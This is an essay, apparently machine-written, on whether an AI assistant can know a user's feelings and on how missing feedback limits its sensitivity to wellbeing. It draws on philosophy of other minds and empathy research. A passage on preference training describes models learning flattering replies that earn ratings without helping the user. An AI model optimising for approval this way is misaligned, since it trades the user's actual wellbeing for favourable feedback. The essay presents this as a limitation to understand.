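# Whether a machine can know how a person feels, and how missing feedback limits its sensitivity to human wellbeing

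## What it means to know how someone feels

A feeling is a person's conscious experience of a state such as sadness, relief or pain. Other people don't share that experience, so they rely on signals such as words, facial expressions, tone of voice and answers to questions. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people read these signals, and philosophers have debated for much longer what reading them amounts to. AI assistants, programs that converse in writing or speech, now do some of this reading too. They talk with people about their jobs, health and marriages, and adjust their replies to how the person seems to be doing. Their sensitivity is limited because the signals convey only part of a feeling. It is also limited because the assistant, or the company that builds it, often gets no information about what happened to the person afterwards.

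Late one night a woman writes to an assistant, "I'm fine, just tired", and asks for help with a resignation letter. Suppose she is actually sad. Someone could know that she is sad, or why she is sad and what it means to her, or what her sadness is like. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others.

Knowing that she is sad requires the least of an observer, who can know it without any fellow feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry gives the example of an observer who knows that a woman has been diagnosed with depression and concludes, from general knowledge of the illness, that she feels sad. The assistant has no diagnosis, so it would have to infer sadness from the hour, the letter and the slightly odd "just".

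The reasons for a feeling are harder to know than the feeling itself. Zahavi (2010), in *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding*, discusses an example from the social philosopher Alfred Schutz, who imagined people watching a woodcutter. Schutz thought they could to some extent see the effort in his swing, much as they can see a person's sorrow or rage. To understand why he is chopping, they have to interpret what they see, using some knowledge of his habits, plans and circumstances. The woman's reason could be a promotion that went to someone else, colleagues she will miss, or an illness in the family that has made the job impossible. A good letter would read differently in each case, and in one or two of them it might be better for her to wait a day before sending it, so correctly guessing that she is sad does little to help her if the assistant has the reason wrong.

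Knowing how she feels could also mean knowing what the sadness is like for her. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it), held that nobody has another person's experience first-hand, and he did not think this a defect. As Zahavi explains, Husserl argued that if he had the same access to her mind as to his own, hers would stop being another mind and become part of his. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer made a similar point about telepathy, which he judged "no better than the telephone" because anyone who came to share her sadness that way would have a sadness of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* entry concludes that direct knowledge of another mind seems logically impossible, whatever powers the observer has. This limit applies to a human friend as much as to a machine, but the friend has been sad before,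 and philosophers disagree about how much that helps.

### Feeling, mood, life satisfaction and wellbeing

"Sad" is a loose word, and what we want to know about the woman may last a minute or a decade. What she feels as she types is a momentary feeling. A mood lasts for hours or days and need not be about anything in particular. Her life satisfaction is her overall rating of her life, usually a number from 0 or 1 to 10. Her wellbeing is how well her life is going for her. These can differ without contradiction. She may feel wretched tonight after a cheerful month, rate her life at 7, and be right to leave the job.

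Official statistics make similar distinctions. In its guidelines for national surveys, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides subjective wellbeing into three parts: affect (feelings, usually at a particular time), life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it) and eudaimonia (roughly, the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile). Subjective wellbeing is only one component of wellbeing in the OECD's scheme, alongside income, health, safety, social connections and several others.

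The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts philosophers' accounts of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, usually including friendship and knowledge, benefit a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

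The choice among these theories matters for inferring wellbeing from feelings. A complete record of the woman's pleasures and pains would settle how her life was going if hedonism is true, but not on the other two views. A well-known thought experiment by Robert Nozick shows why many people favor those views. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in without knowing it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Hedonists have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing them quickly. Desire theories face a problem too. Derek Parfit described an addict who wakes every morning with a strong desire for a drug, always gets it, and takes no pleasure in it. If we just count satisfied desires, his life is a great success. So on most theories, even an assistant that read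 feelings without error would lack some of the information it needs to tell whether it had done the woman any good.

### Thick and thin doubts

Many philosophers have thought that we can observe other people's behaviour but never their minds. The question of how we can then know that other minds exist is called the problem of other minds. The philosopher Anita Avramides distinguishes two doubts about other minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts her distinction. The thick doubt derives from Descartes, who imagined an evil demon deceiving him about the entire external world. Such a demon might also have made everyone else an automaton that moves and talks as people do but feels nothing. The thin doubt is the ordinary one that arises because people are sometimes wrong about what someone else is thinking or feeling.

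Settling the thick doubt, about whether other people have minds, would do little to settle the thin one, about what a particular person thinks or feels. Even conclusive proof that other people have minds would not show whether the woman at the keyboard is sad, relieved or just short of sleep. Zahavi remarks that, conversely, uncertainty about what exactly someone believes or intends does not lead people to wonder whether she has a mind at all. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) quotes a comparison by Nathalie Duddington, who wrote about other minds early in the twentieth century. She said that perceiving a mind does not reveal all its thoughts and feelings, just as perceiving a table does not reveal its atoms.

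For a machine that serves people, the practical doubt is whether a particular user is sad now, how sad, and about what. Its developers already assume that users can suffer, or they would have no reason to care how users feel. Mistakes about this user's feelings are common and have ordinary causes, such as people saying "fine" out of politeness, out of habit, or because they do not want to discuss their feelings with a computer. Gomes (2017), in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, takes the real philosophical problem to be how anyone gets such things right, whether by perception, by inference or in some other way, but researchers can count the mistakes without solving it.

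### How researchers score an estimate

Checking an estimate of someone's feelings requires a reference standard to compare it with. That standard is nearly always self-report, meaning what the person says about her own state or marks on a scale, though self-report has faults of its own. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how closely an observer's estimate matches that report.

In a typical study, *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed 14 people talking about the four most positive and four most negative events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. Each narrator then watched the recordings and moved a slider between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they had felt at each moment while talking. Other participants later watched some of the clips and used the same slider to show how they believed the narrator was feeling.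 The accuracy score is the correlation between the two series of ratings. It is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when the observer's ratings tend to rise as the narrator's fall.

Suppose the woman with the resignation letter tells her story on video some weeks later, and two observers rate five moments of it. The numbers are invented.

| Moment in the story | Her own rating | Observer A | Observer B |
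|---|---|---|---|
| She arrives at work | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Her manager cancels a meeting | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| She hears that a colleague has her project | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| She sits in the car park | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| She decides to leave | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Her ratings average 4, and they differ from that average by 1, 0, −2, −1 and 2. Observer A's ratings average 6 and differ from their average by 1, 0, −1, −2 and 2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 9. The squared differences in each series sum to 10, so the correlation is 9 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.90. Observer B's correlation is −0.45, yet B's ratings are closer to hers on average, off by 1.6 points compared with 2 for A's. Observer A tracks the changes in her feelings very well but thinks throughout that she is happier than she is. A high correlation therefore shows that an observer notices when things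 get better or worse for someone, but the observer could still fail to notice that she is in a bad way, which may be the more urgent matter for an assistant at midnight.

In the real study, 33 observers each rated 20 clips, giving 660 scores that averaged 0.47 and ranged from −0.82 to 0.99. Observers' self-rated empathy alone had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Accuracy was higher with narrators who tended to show their emotions (a correlation of 0.21), although observers still averaged 0.34 with the least expressive quarter. Observers who rated themselves as more empathic had an advantage only with expressive narrators. What looks like an observer's skill therefore depends partly on the person being observed, and a woman who writes "I'm fine, just tired" gives any observer less to work with. A follow-up, *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger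 and Ochsner, 2009), gave observers only the picture, only the sound, or both, and found that what they heard, above all the words, mattered most. That is encouraging for a system that works in text, though people also use words to hide their feelings.

Zaki and colleagues scored only how positive or negative a person felt, not what the feeling was about. Other studies come closer to the reasons for a feeling by asking observers to write down what the narrator was thinking at set points. No version of the method tests whether an observer knows what the feeling is like. Zaki's narrators were willing to talk about emotional events on camera, and the researchers excluded recordings from three who refused permission or whose self-ratings hardly varied. Such samples probably include few people who keep their feelings to themselves.

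### From ratings to behaviour

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or optimises in place of the one that matters. People use proxies for good reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences partly because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, whereas preferences could be inferred from people's choices. A thumbs-up beneath an assistant's draft letter is also a proxy. It is easy to collect and presumably more common when the assistant has helped. A modest link between thumbs-ups and wellbeing may be good enough for monitoring a product, but a system optimised for thumbs-ups will also find replies that earn them without helping the person, or while harming her.

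Preference-based training applies this kind of pressure. A developer starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a paid rater or a user picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores one point higher, people prefer it in about 73 comparisons out of 100. The developer then adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original version. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference-based training. Some variants skip the reward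 model and train the language model directly on the choices. Suppose reply A praises the woman's courage and drafts her letter, while reply B drafts it and asks whether something happened today. If raters tend to prefer A, the language model will learn to write more replies like A, both to her and to everyone whose messages resemble hers. Training takes into account any good that B would have done her only to the extent that raters foresaw it and favored B because of it.

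### From feeling to feedback

The chain from the woman's sadness to any later change in the assistant has six links. Her feeling produces signals, which here are the sentence she types, the hour, and the request itself. The system uses these signals to estimate her state. The estimate may be an explicit label or only a shift in which words the system is likely to produce next. It shapes the system's action, which here is the reply and the draft. The action's effect on her is the difference between how she fares over the following months and how she would have fared with a different reply. The last link is feedback, which is whatever news of that effect reaches the system or its developer.

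Information about how a person feels can be lost at every step, for unrelated reasons. The person may hide the feeling, so the system gets no signal. The system may misread the signal it gets. Or it may read the signal correctly and still write the reply that raters like. Much research focuses on recognizing emotion better, which fixes only the misreading.

A feedback gap is an effect of a system's action on a person that neither the system nor its developer gets usable information about. In the woman's case, the record may stop when she copies the letter and closes the window, perhaps after leaving a thumbs-up. Her employer has not read the letter yet, and most of its effects on her life have not happened. The gap limits the system's sensitivity, which is greater the smaller the effect on wellbeing needed to change what the system does. If her rating is the only feedback, two replies that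 earn the same rating count equally in training, even if one of them leaves her out of work and regretting it in the spring.

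## Whether a machine without feelings could know them

A friend who got the woman's message would have been sad himself at some time, and might remember saying he was fine when he wasn't. An assistant presumably has no such memories to draw on. A sceptic can turn the difference into an argument:

1. People know what others feel by extending their own case to them.
2. A machine feels nothing, so it has no case of its own.
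3. Therefore a machine cannot know what people feel.

Nobody has settled whether a machine could have feelings, so premise 2 may be false. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if reasoning from one's own feelings is the only way to know what someone else feels. If people have other ways, a machine might be able to use one of them.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*, defends the premise in this strong form. On his account, someone in pain knows that he is in pain, what pain is, and what it makes him do, such as wince or complain. When he sees another person wince, he recalls which state goes with his own wincing and attributes it to her. McGinn thinks we cannot even imagine a creature that knew other minds without knowing its own. He admits that the method is risky, because it generalizes from one mind to all the rest and because another person's wince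 might go with a different state. But he dismisses the two main rivals, perception and scientific inference, in one sentence, without explaining why. The sceptic needs a reason to reject them, so both are worth examining.

### Analogy and best explanation

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of the argument from one's own case, an argument from analogy, in 1865. He reasoned that other people have bodies like his and behave in ways that he knows from experience feelings cause in him, so they have feelings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two standard objections, that nobody could check the conclusion, even in principle, and that the argument generalizes from a single case. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied to the first that nobody could refute the conclusion either. Ayer replied to the second that a person observes the link between feeling and behaviour countless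 times and in many settings, though all his observations are of himself.

A machine without feelings cannot use Mill's argument. If it tried, it would wrongly conclude that the woman who types sentences about sadness isn't sad, because it produces such sentences without being sad itself. A language model instead has a huge amount of text in which people describe what happened to them, what they did and how they felt. If one's own case matters as evidence about which feelings go with which behaviour, these millions of second-hand cases may well be better evidence than the one case a person knows from the inside. But they are no substitute for it if a person has to have been sad to understand what the word "sad" means.

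Norman Malcolm, drawing on Wittgenstein, denied that anyone learns words for feelings from his own case. If a man named his pain by looking inward, any use of the word that seemed right to him would be right, so there would be no difference between using it correctly and incorrectly. Malcolm thought that behaviour is a criterion of feeling, part of how people use the words, and not just a symptom of something hidden. If he was correct, the sceptic is wrong to doubt that we can know other people's feelings. It doesn't follow that a machine understands the words, since Malcolm's criteria belong to the shared practices of creatures who wince and cry.

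Many philosophers now prefer an argument from best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what they observe. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we have the same kind of reason to believe in other people's mental states. He found three alternatives implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that he alone has mental states behind his behaviour, and that others have mental states of an entirely different kind. Pargetter thought this argument needed no appeal to one's own case and could cover animals whose behaviour is quite unlike ours, which Mill's argument does badly.

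Pargetter's argument does not obviously exclude a machine. The assistant could compare sadness, relief and ordinary fatigue as explanations for the hour, the letter and the phrase "just tired", and conclude that sadness explains them best. Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that behaviour by itself is not enough, and that people who explain it by feelings rely on what they know from their own case. For example, a machine might posit an inner state S that makes people cry, sleep badly and write letters at midnight. It might predict all of these well, but nothing in the hypothesis would identify S as a feeling rather than, say, a hormone level. A person who has been sad can fill in that part from memory.

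A machine without feelings would have to learn what they are from people's descriptions, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor suggested in 1965 that children learn about mental states while learning to talk, rather than by introspection. On this view, they learn how feelings and behaviour are connected and how to explain one by the other. Training a language model is somewhat similar, although a child learning the word "sad" is often sad at the time.

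### Perception and testimony

Some philosophers think we need no argument to know what others feel, because we can perceive it. Max Scheler, an early phenomenologist, held that we are directly acquainted with a person's joy in her laughter and her shame in her blushing. Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote that he perceives someone's grief or anger in her conduct, face or hands without drawing on any suffering of his own. John McDowell, an analytic philosopher, says that one can literally perceive in a face that somebody is in pain. If she is pretending, the observer only seems to perceive it, but McDowell thinks this possibility does not reduce the honest cases to guesswork.

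If these philosophers are right, the sceptic's first premise is false. But they are describing what conscious observers experience, which limits how far their view applies to a machine. Fred Dretske's account is easier to apply. He observed that one can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat, and can similarly see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger. This requires that Tom would not look angry to the observer unless he were. Dretske thought Tom's behaviour could meet this requirement only under certain conditions and for people who know him well, such as his wife. A system with a camera and years of contact with Tom might meet it, but an assistant with two lines of text from a stranger is unlikely to.

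Gomes uses J. L. Austin's example of a pig to distinguish perception from evidence. Someone who finds tracks and buckets of pig food has evidence that a pig is around. When the pig walks out in front of him, he stops gathering evidence because he can see it. In a text conversation, the reader has only evidence of how the writer feels, such as the hour, the letter and the odd "just". A friend who received the same message on his phone would have no better evidence.

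The most common way to find out how someone feels is to hear it from her. Philosophers have mostly ignored such testimony in this debate, as Gomes (2014) complains in *Testimony and Other Minds*. He argues that testimony is a basic source of knowledge of other minds, meaning that a hearer can learn from it even if he has no other source of such knowledge. The obvious objection is that this is circular. To learn from Priya's words that she is tired, a hearer must take them to express her thoughts, so he must already know that she has thoughts. H. H. Price made this objection in 1938, and Quassim Cassam and Barry Stroud have since made versions of it.

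Gomes accepts that the hearer must know that Priya is a thinker but denies that he must know it independently. Her remark gives him reason to believe both that she is tired and that she has a mind. Gomes compares this with seeing a pig in the garden, from which you can also learn that you are seeing and not dreaming. Some philosophers will find this reply as circular as the original claim. Gomes acknowledges the worry but notes that Cassam accepts the same reasoning about perception. He adds that we depend on testimony about minds in a way we don't about most other things. The hearer can check the weather in Manchester without asking anyone, but it is hard to see how he could learn what Priya is picturing or hoping for unless she told him.

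Of all these sources, testimony is the most open to a machine, because nothing in Gomes's account requires the hearer to have felt what the speaker reports. He imagines a society where all romance is private, so that everyone depends on gossip to learn about other people's affairs. Presumably a listener who had never been in love could learn from the gossip as well as anyone. A machine may not "take" words to express thoughts in the way Gomes has in mind, but that would not matter on a simpler view he mentions, reliabilism, which requires only that believing what people say is a reliable way of getting things right.

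But testimony can pass on only what the speaker knows and is willing to say, and the woman has said that she is fine. The assistant will be wrong if it takes her word for it, and if it weighs her word against the hour and the letter, it is again inferring the best explanation. Most real cases probably mix testimony and inference in this way. Melnyk thought that a full answer to the problem of other minds might need several approaches, and Gomes points out that infants can't testify, so some of our knowledge of other minds has to come from elsewhere.

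None of these accounts gives the friend direct access to the woman's sadness. Ayer's point about telepathy rules that out for every observer, so the sceptic cannot hold the lack of it against a machine. Ayer contrasted this with the past, where somebody born earlier could have witnessed an event that we missed, whereas one person cannot be another. The friend's advantage over a machine is that he can extrapolate from his own feelings, but extrapolation often fails. The observers in the video study by Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner all had feelings of their own, and they still misread some clips badly.

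### People who have never felt pain

The few people with congenital insensitivity to pain are in something like the machine's position with respect to one kind of feeling. They have felt little or no physical pain since birth because the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals do not work. If knowing another person's pain requires having felt pain, they should be bad at judging it. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer compared twelve such patients with a control group in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006). According to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), which describes the methods, none of the patients grimaced or pulled away from prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, or contact at 0 and 50 degrees.

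The researchers tested how people judge pain in three ways. Participants read descriptions of events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without painkillers, and rated how painful each would be for other people on a scale from 1 to 10. They also judged pain from facial expressions. Finally, they watched video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from the bar, and rated the victim's pain on the same scale. The clips contained no visible or audible reaction from the victim. All participants also filled in a questionnaire on emotional empathy, meaning their tendency to feel what others feel.

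| What participants judged | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Painful events described in words | No difference |
| Pain shown in faces | Very similar |
| Accidents on video, with no sign of the victim's reaction | Lower and more variable ratings, with less distress at watching |

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people know others' feelings only by extending their own case. Patients who had never felt a dentist's drill knew roughly how much it would hurt someone else, presumably because other people had told them or shown them. They did worse when they had only the event to judge from and had to imagine the pain themselves. If an assistant that works in text is like these patients, it should find a described toothache easier to judge than a catastrophe mentioned in passing. The woman's message is closer to the silent videos because it reports a drastic step and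 almost no reaction.

The study measured success by agreement with the controls. The video clips came from a website of funny accidents, and presumably nobody had asked the victims how much it hurt, so the patients' ratings were low only in comparison with the controls' guesses. The study also had only twelve patients, though the condition is so rare that a much larger group would be difficult to find.

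A more serious problem with applying the result to machines is that the patients lacked only one kind of feeling, pain. They could still feel fear, embarrassment and grief, and they seem to have used these feelings to judge other people's pain. Danziger and colleagues found a strong relation between emotional empathy and judgements of pain, from both faces and accidents, among patients but not among controls. Patients who were more inclined to share others' feelings apparently judged pain better, and a machine with no feelings would have no such empathy to use.

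A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron suggests how patients compensate. They predicted that patients might represent others' pain using regions along the brain's midline that are active when people take someone else's emotional perspective, according to a passage quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). The British Psychological Society reports that more empathic patients showed more activity in those regions while watching painful clips, but that controls did not show this pattern. Perhaps the patients were using reasoning to understand pain that the controls could simulate. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, brain-imaging researcher Marco Loggia suggested that the same regions might help a man to understand menstrual pain, or anyone to sympathize with a dog that has hurt its tail.

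### What the sadness is like

All of this concerns knowing that someone is in pain, and how much. The sceptic has a stronger case when the question is what that person's pain or sadness is like. Thomas Nagel raised that question in 1974 with the example of a bat, which finds its way around by echoes. A zoologist could describe the bat's sonar and brain in every detail and still not know what perceiving the world that way is like for the bat. Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*, says that philosophers often compare Nagel's argument with one by Frank Jackson, although Jackson carefully distinguished the two.

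Jackson's argument is about Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see red. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) says that part of what she learns is how impoverished her conception of other people's mental lives has been all along. Jackson used the story to attack physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, the underlying idea is that complete physical knowledge of another conscious being might leave out how its experiences feel. A language model trained on everything ever written about sadness would be rather like Mary before her release, though its training would cover much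 less neuroscience than she has learned.

Philosophers dispute what Mary gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions behind Jackson's argument, including that Mary learns anything at all and that what she learns is information. If Mary does learn information, there is a fact about the woman that a machine without feelings can never know.

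Defenders of the ability hypothesis say that Mary acquires abilities to imagine, remember and recognize red, rather than information, much as someone who learns to swim acquires a skill. On this view the assistant would lack the skill of imagining sadness, but it could still learn any fact about the woman. The skill might still be useful, since putting oneself in somebody's place is one way to guess what she will want to hear. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that Mary could not have gained those abilities without first coming to know what red is like, so the hypothesis leaves open whether she has also learned a fact.

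Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary becomes acquainted with red. The encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument* explains that Conee distinguishes acquaintance from both factual knowledge and skill, and that it requires being aware of a thing in the most direct way possible. A person can be that directly aware of an experience only by having it, so a machine that felt nothing would not be acquainted with sadness. But the friend is not acquainted with the woman's sadness either, only with his own, which he assumes is similar. If sadness makes him slow but makes her restless, he will be mistaken when he tells her that he knows just how she feels.

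Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says we have a strong but mistaken intuition that Mary learns something new about how things are. He attributes it to sensory experience, which he says seems to give us information about the inner nature of things but does not. The dispute affects only part of what a helper needs. To decide whether to ask the woman if something happened today, an assistant needs to know that she is sad, how sad, and why. Knowing what her sadness feels like would probably matter more if she wanted company.

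### Whether reliable estimates are knowledge

On some accounts of knowledge, a machine whose estimates of people's feelings were usually right could know how they felt. Externalists about knowledge, including Dretske, Robert Nozick and Alvin Goldman, think that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends largely on how it is connected to the facts, and that the believer need not be able to defend it against a sceptic. Under reliabilism, the simplest version of externalism, it doesn't matter whether the reliable process that produces a belief uses feelings or arithmetic. Later evidence on how accurate models are would then bear directly on how much they know.

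It is less clear how reliable a system must be, or on which cases to measure its reliability. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant for help with a letter, and 100 of them are sad. The system flags 80 of the sad people and, by mistake, 90 of the other 900. It is right about 890 people, or 89%, but only 80 of the 170 people it flags are sad, so a flag is wrong more often than right. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 900 people, or 90%. By Dretske's standard, the system does not know that the 80 sad people it flags are sad, because it would give the same flag to many people who are not. The system may also be much less accurate for people who say they are fine than its overall score suggests.

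Critics of externalism often bring up the thermometer. A good thermometer indicates the temperature of a room more reliably than anyone in it, but nobody thinks it knows that the room is warm. An externalist can reply that knowledge requires belief, and a thermometer has none. Dretske, for instance, held that seeing that Tom is angry has "positive belief content". The question is then whether a language model has beliefs. Unlike a thermometer, it can at least use an estimate of sadness in many ways, such as softening a sentence in the letter, suggesting a reason for the mood, or changing course when the woman corrects it.

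Another reply is that knowledge requires more than reliability. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives a wrong reading and can't detect the problem. One could require a machine to recognize when its evidence is poor, so that among the people it judges 70% likely to be sad, about 70% are. Developers can test for this, and many people would fail. Austin set a still higher standard. As Gomes explains, Austin thought that evidence could justify a belief but that only proof, such as we get when the pig is in plain view, could give knowledge. By that standard, neither the assistant nor a friend who has read the same message knows that the woman is sad.

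### Knowing and caring

Many people object to machine empathy mainly for reasons other than accuracy. Anat Perry argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her reasons at length to dispute them. People like empathic messages from an AI until they learn the source, and Perry thinks this discovery destroys any sense that someone is sharing their pain or joy. She also thinks people value empathy partly because the person offering it gives something up. A friend who stays up until two to comfort someone has chosen to give them that time, whereas an assistant gives up nothing and would do the same for anyone.

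Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathic AI faces obstacles in principle, and that AI cannot replace human empathy in healthcare. According to the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar point at a Harvard event in 2026. She said that there is nobody on the other side of the screen who cares, and that it is a mistake even to call the simulation "empathic".

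Psychologists distinguish several components of empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding how another person sees and experiences her situation, affective empathy is feeling something of what she feels, and empathic concern is being motivated to help her. Tagesson and Stenseke cite both Perry and Montemayor's group to support the claim that AI already has cognitive empathy to a degree, because it can detect and identify emotions. But these critics deny that a machine shares the feeling or cares about the person. If a machine feels nothing, it doesn't share the feeling, so someone who wanted company in her grief hasn't got it, however accurately the machine identifies her emotions.

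Tagesson and Stenseke reply that empathy can have value whether or not the recipient believes in it, as a parent's does for a child who doubts it. They add that attitudes towards AI can change. In one experiment they describe, participants who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic than others did. This is good evidence of how people perceive an AI, but not of whether it cares. If anything, it supports Véliz's concern that a show of empathy misleads users into thinking that a chatbot understands them and cares about their interests. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that there may be obstacles in principle to full artificial empathy, and consider these a more legitimate reason for doubt than recipients' attitudes.

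A person can know how someone feels without caring about it. Scheler described someone who sees that a child's face expresses distress and remains indifferent. A confidence trickster may also read his victims very well. Caring does not guarantee knowledge either, since a devoted father may misread his daughter for years. So a machine's lack of care does not by itself show that it is ignorant of how people feel.

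But caring affects what an observer finds out. People tell more to someone they believe is on their side, and someone who cares has a reason to keep asking when the answer is "fine". A good friend will also call the woman at the end of the week to ask how the manager took the letter, and he may learn from her answer that he misjudged her mood that night. An assistant won't learn this unless she comes back and mentions it, or the developer has given it a way to ask.

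## What people's own reports of their feelings reveal

If the assistant had a way to ask, it could message the woman at the end of the week and have her rate how she had been feeling from 0 to 10. Suppose she answers 6. To give that number, she has to notice how she feels now, remember how she felt during the rest of the week, turn those feelings into a point on the scale, and decide whether to share it with a computer. She could go wrong at any of these steps, and the assistant would still receive only the number 6.

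### Noticing a feeling

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are bad at introspection, or judging their own current experience. Descartes thought a person could be sure of this experience even if she doubted everything else. Schwitzgebel asks readers whether joy is in the head or the gut, and whether it feels the same each time or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes more of an expansiveness. Most people find such questions hard, though they can say at once how many wheels a car has.

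In another of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger, finds none, and tells her so. But he thinks he is wrong, as he usually is in these situations, and that she reads his face better than he introspects.

The questions about joy are harder than the one the assistant asked. The woman might be right that she is sad without knowing whether her sadness is in her chest or her head. The dishes example is more worrying, because there Schwitzgebel's mistake is about whether he is angry at all. Perhaps his anger was only a readiness to snap and not something he felt, in which case he described his experience correctly. He doubts that every such mistake can be explained this way. He admits that his picture of himself probably influenced his answer, but expects the same to be true of most judgements people make about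 their emotions. His argument rests on examples, so it doesn't show how often people are wrong. He accepts that some judgements about experience, such as that one is seeing red, are about as safe as judgements about a chair in plain view.

Schwitzgebel also suspects that people know little about what brings them pleasure. He asks whether you are happier weeding or at a restaurant with your family, and thinks few people have checked. An assistant that asks the woman what would cheer her up relies on her having checked what makes her happy.

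The causes of a feeling are harder still to report. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers reported the same emotional impact either way, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more powerful.

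Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the actual causes. These explanations are often right, because common beliefs about causes are often right, but they miss causes that seem too small or too odd. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated bedroom.

This evidence has limits, some of which the two psychologists point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their error rates don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They also grant that a person knows more about her own emotions than an observer does. If the woman says that she is sad because of her manager, their work gives more reason to doubt that the manager is the cause than to doubt that she is sad. But the resignation letter is about the manager, and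 if a month of bad sleep caused her sadness, she would need something other than a resignation.

Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with two other psychologists, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, as typical of how polarized opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended what people say while a thought is still in their minds, but were more doubtful about explanations given afterwards. If they are right, careful methods of collecting reports might still work, and Hurlburt has spent about five decades on one.

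*Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Hurlburt, 2017) describes a method in which participants carry a beeper that goes off at random during their day. At each beep, they jot down what they were experiencing at that moment, and an interviewer later helps them describe it. A journalist who tried the method for Prospect's *The thinking man's experiment* never knew whether the next beep would come in one minute or 59, and had a video call with Hurlburt after collecting six. Because participants take notes right away, they have little time to forget, and the random timing stops them from choosing moments that fit their idea of themselves.

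Hurlburt agrees with much of Schwitzgebel's criticism. Hurlburt and Heavey (2004) report that people, including psychologists and philosophers, are often substantially mistaken when they describe their inner experience from the armchair, and that a careful method surprises them. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether such a method solves the problem. A participant's surprise shows that her beeped reports differ from what she believed before, but not that they are correct, since nobody can compare them with the experience itself. Piccinini (2011) defends the method's scientific standing in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*. Other investigators can repeat the beeps and the interviews, and if they get similar results, the method is at least consistent, though everyone who uses it could still be making the same mistake.

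Neither side gives much reason to distrust a person's direct answer to a simple question about the present. To find out whether the woman is sad, the assistant is better off asking how she feels right now than what sort of person she is or why she feels as she does.

### Remembering a feeling

Her answer about her week also depends on her memory. Clinicians often ask questions that rely on memory. For example, the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, covers the previous two weeks.

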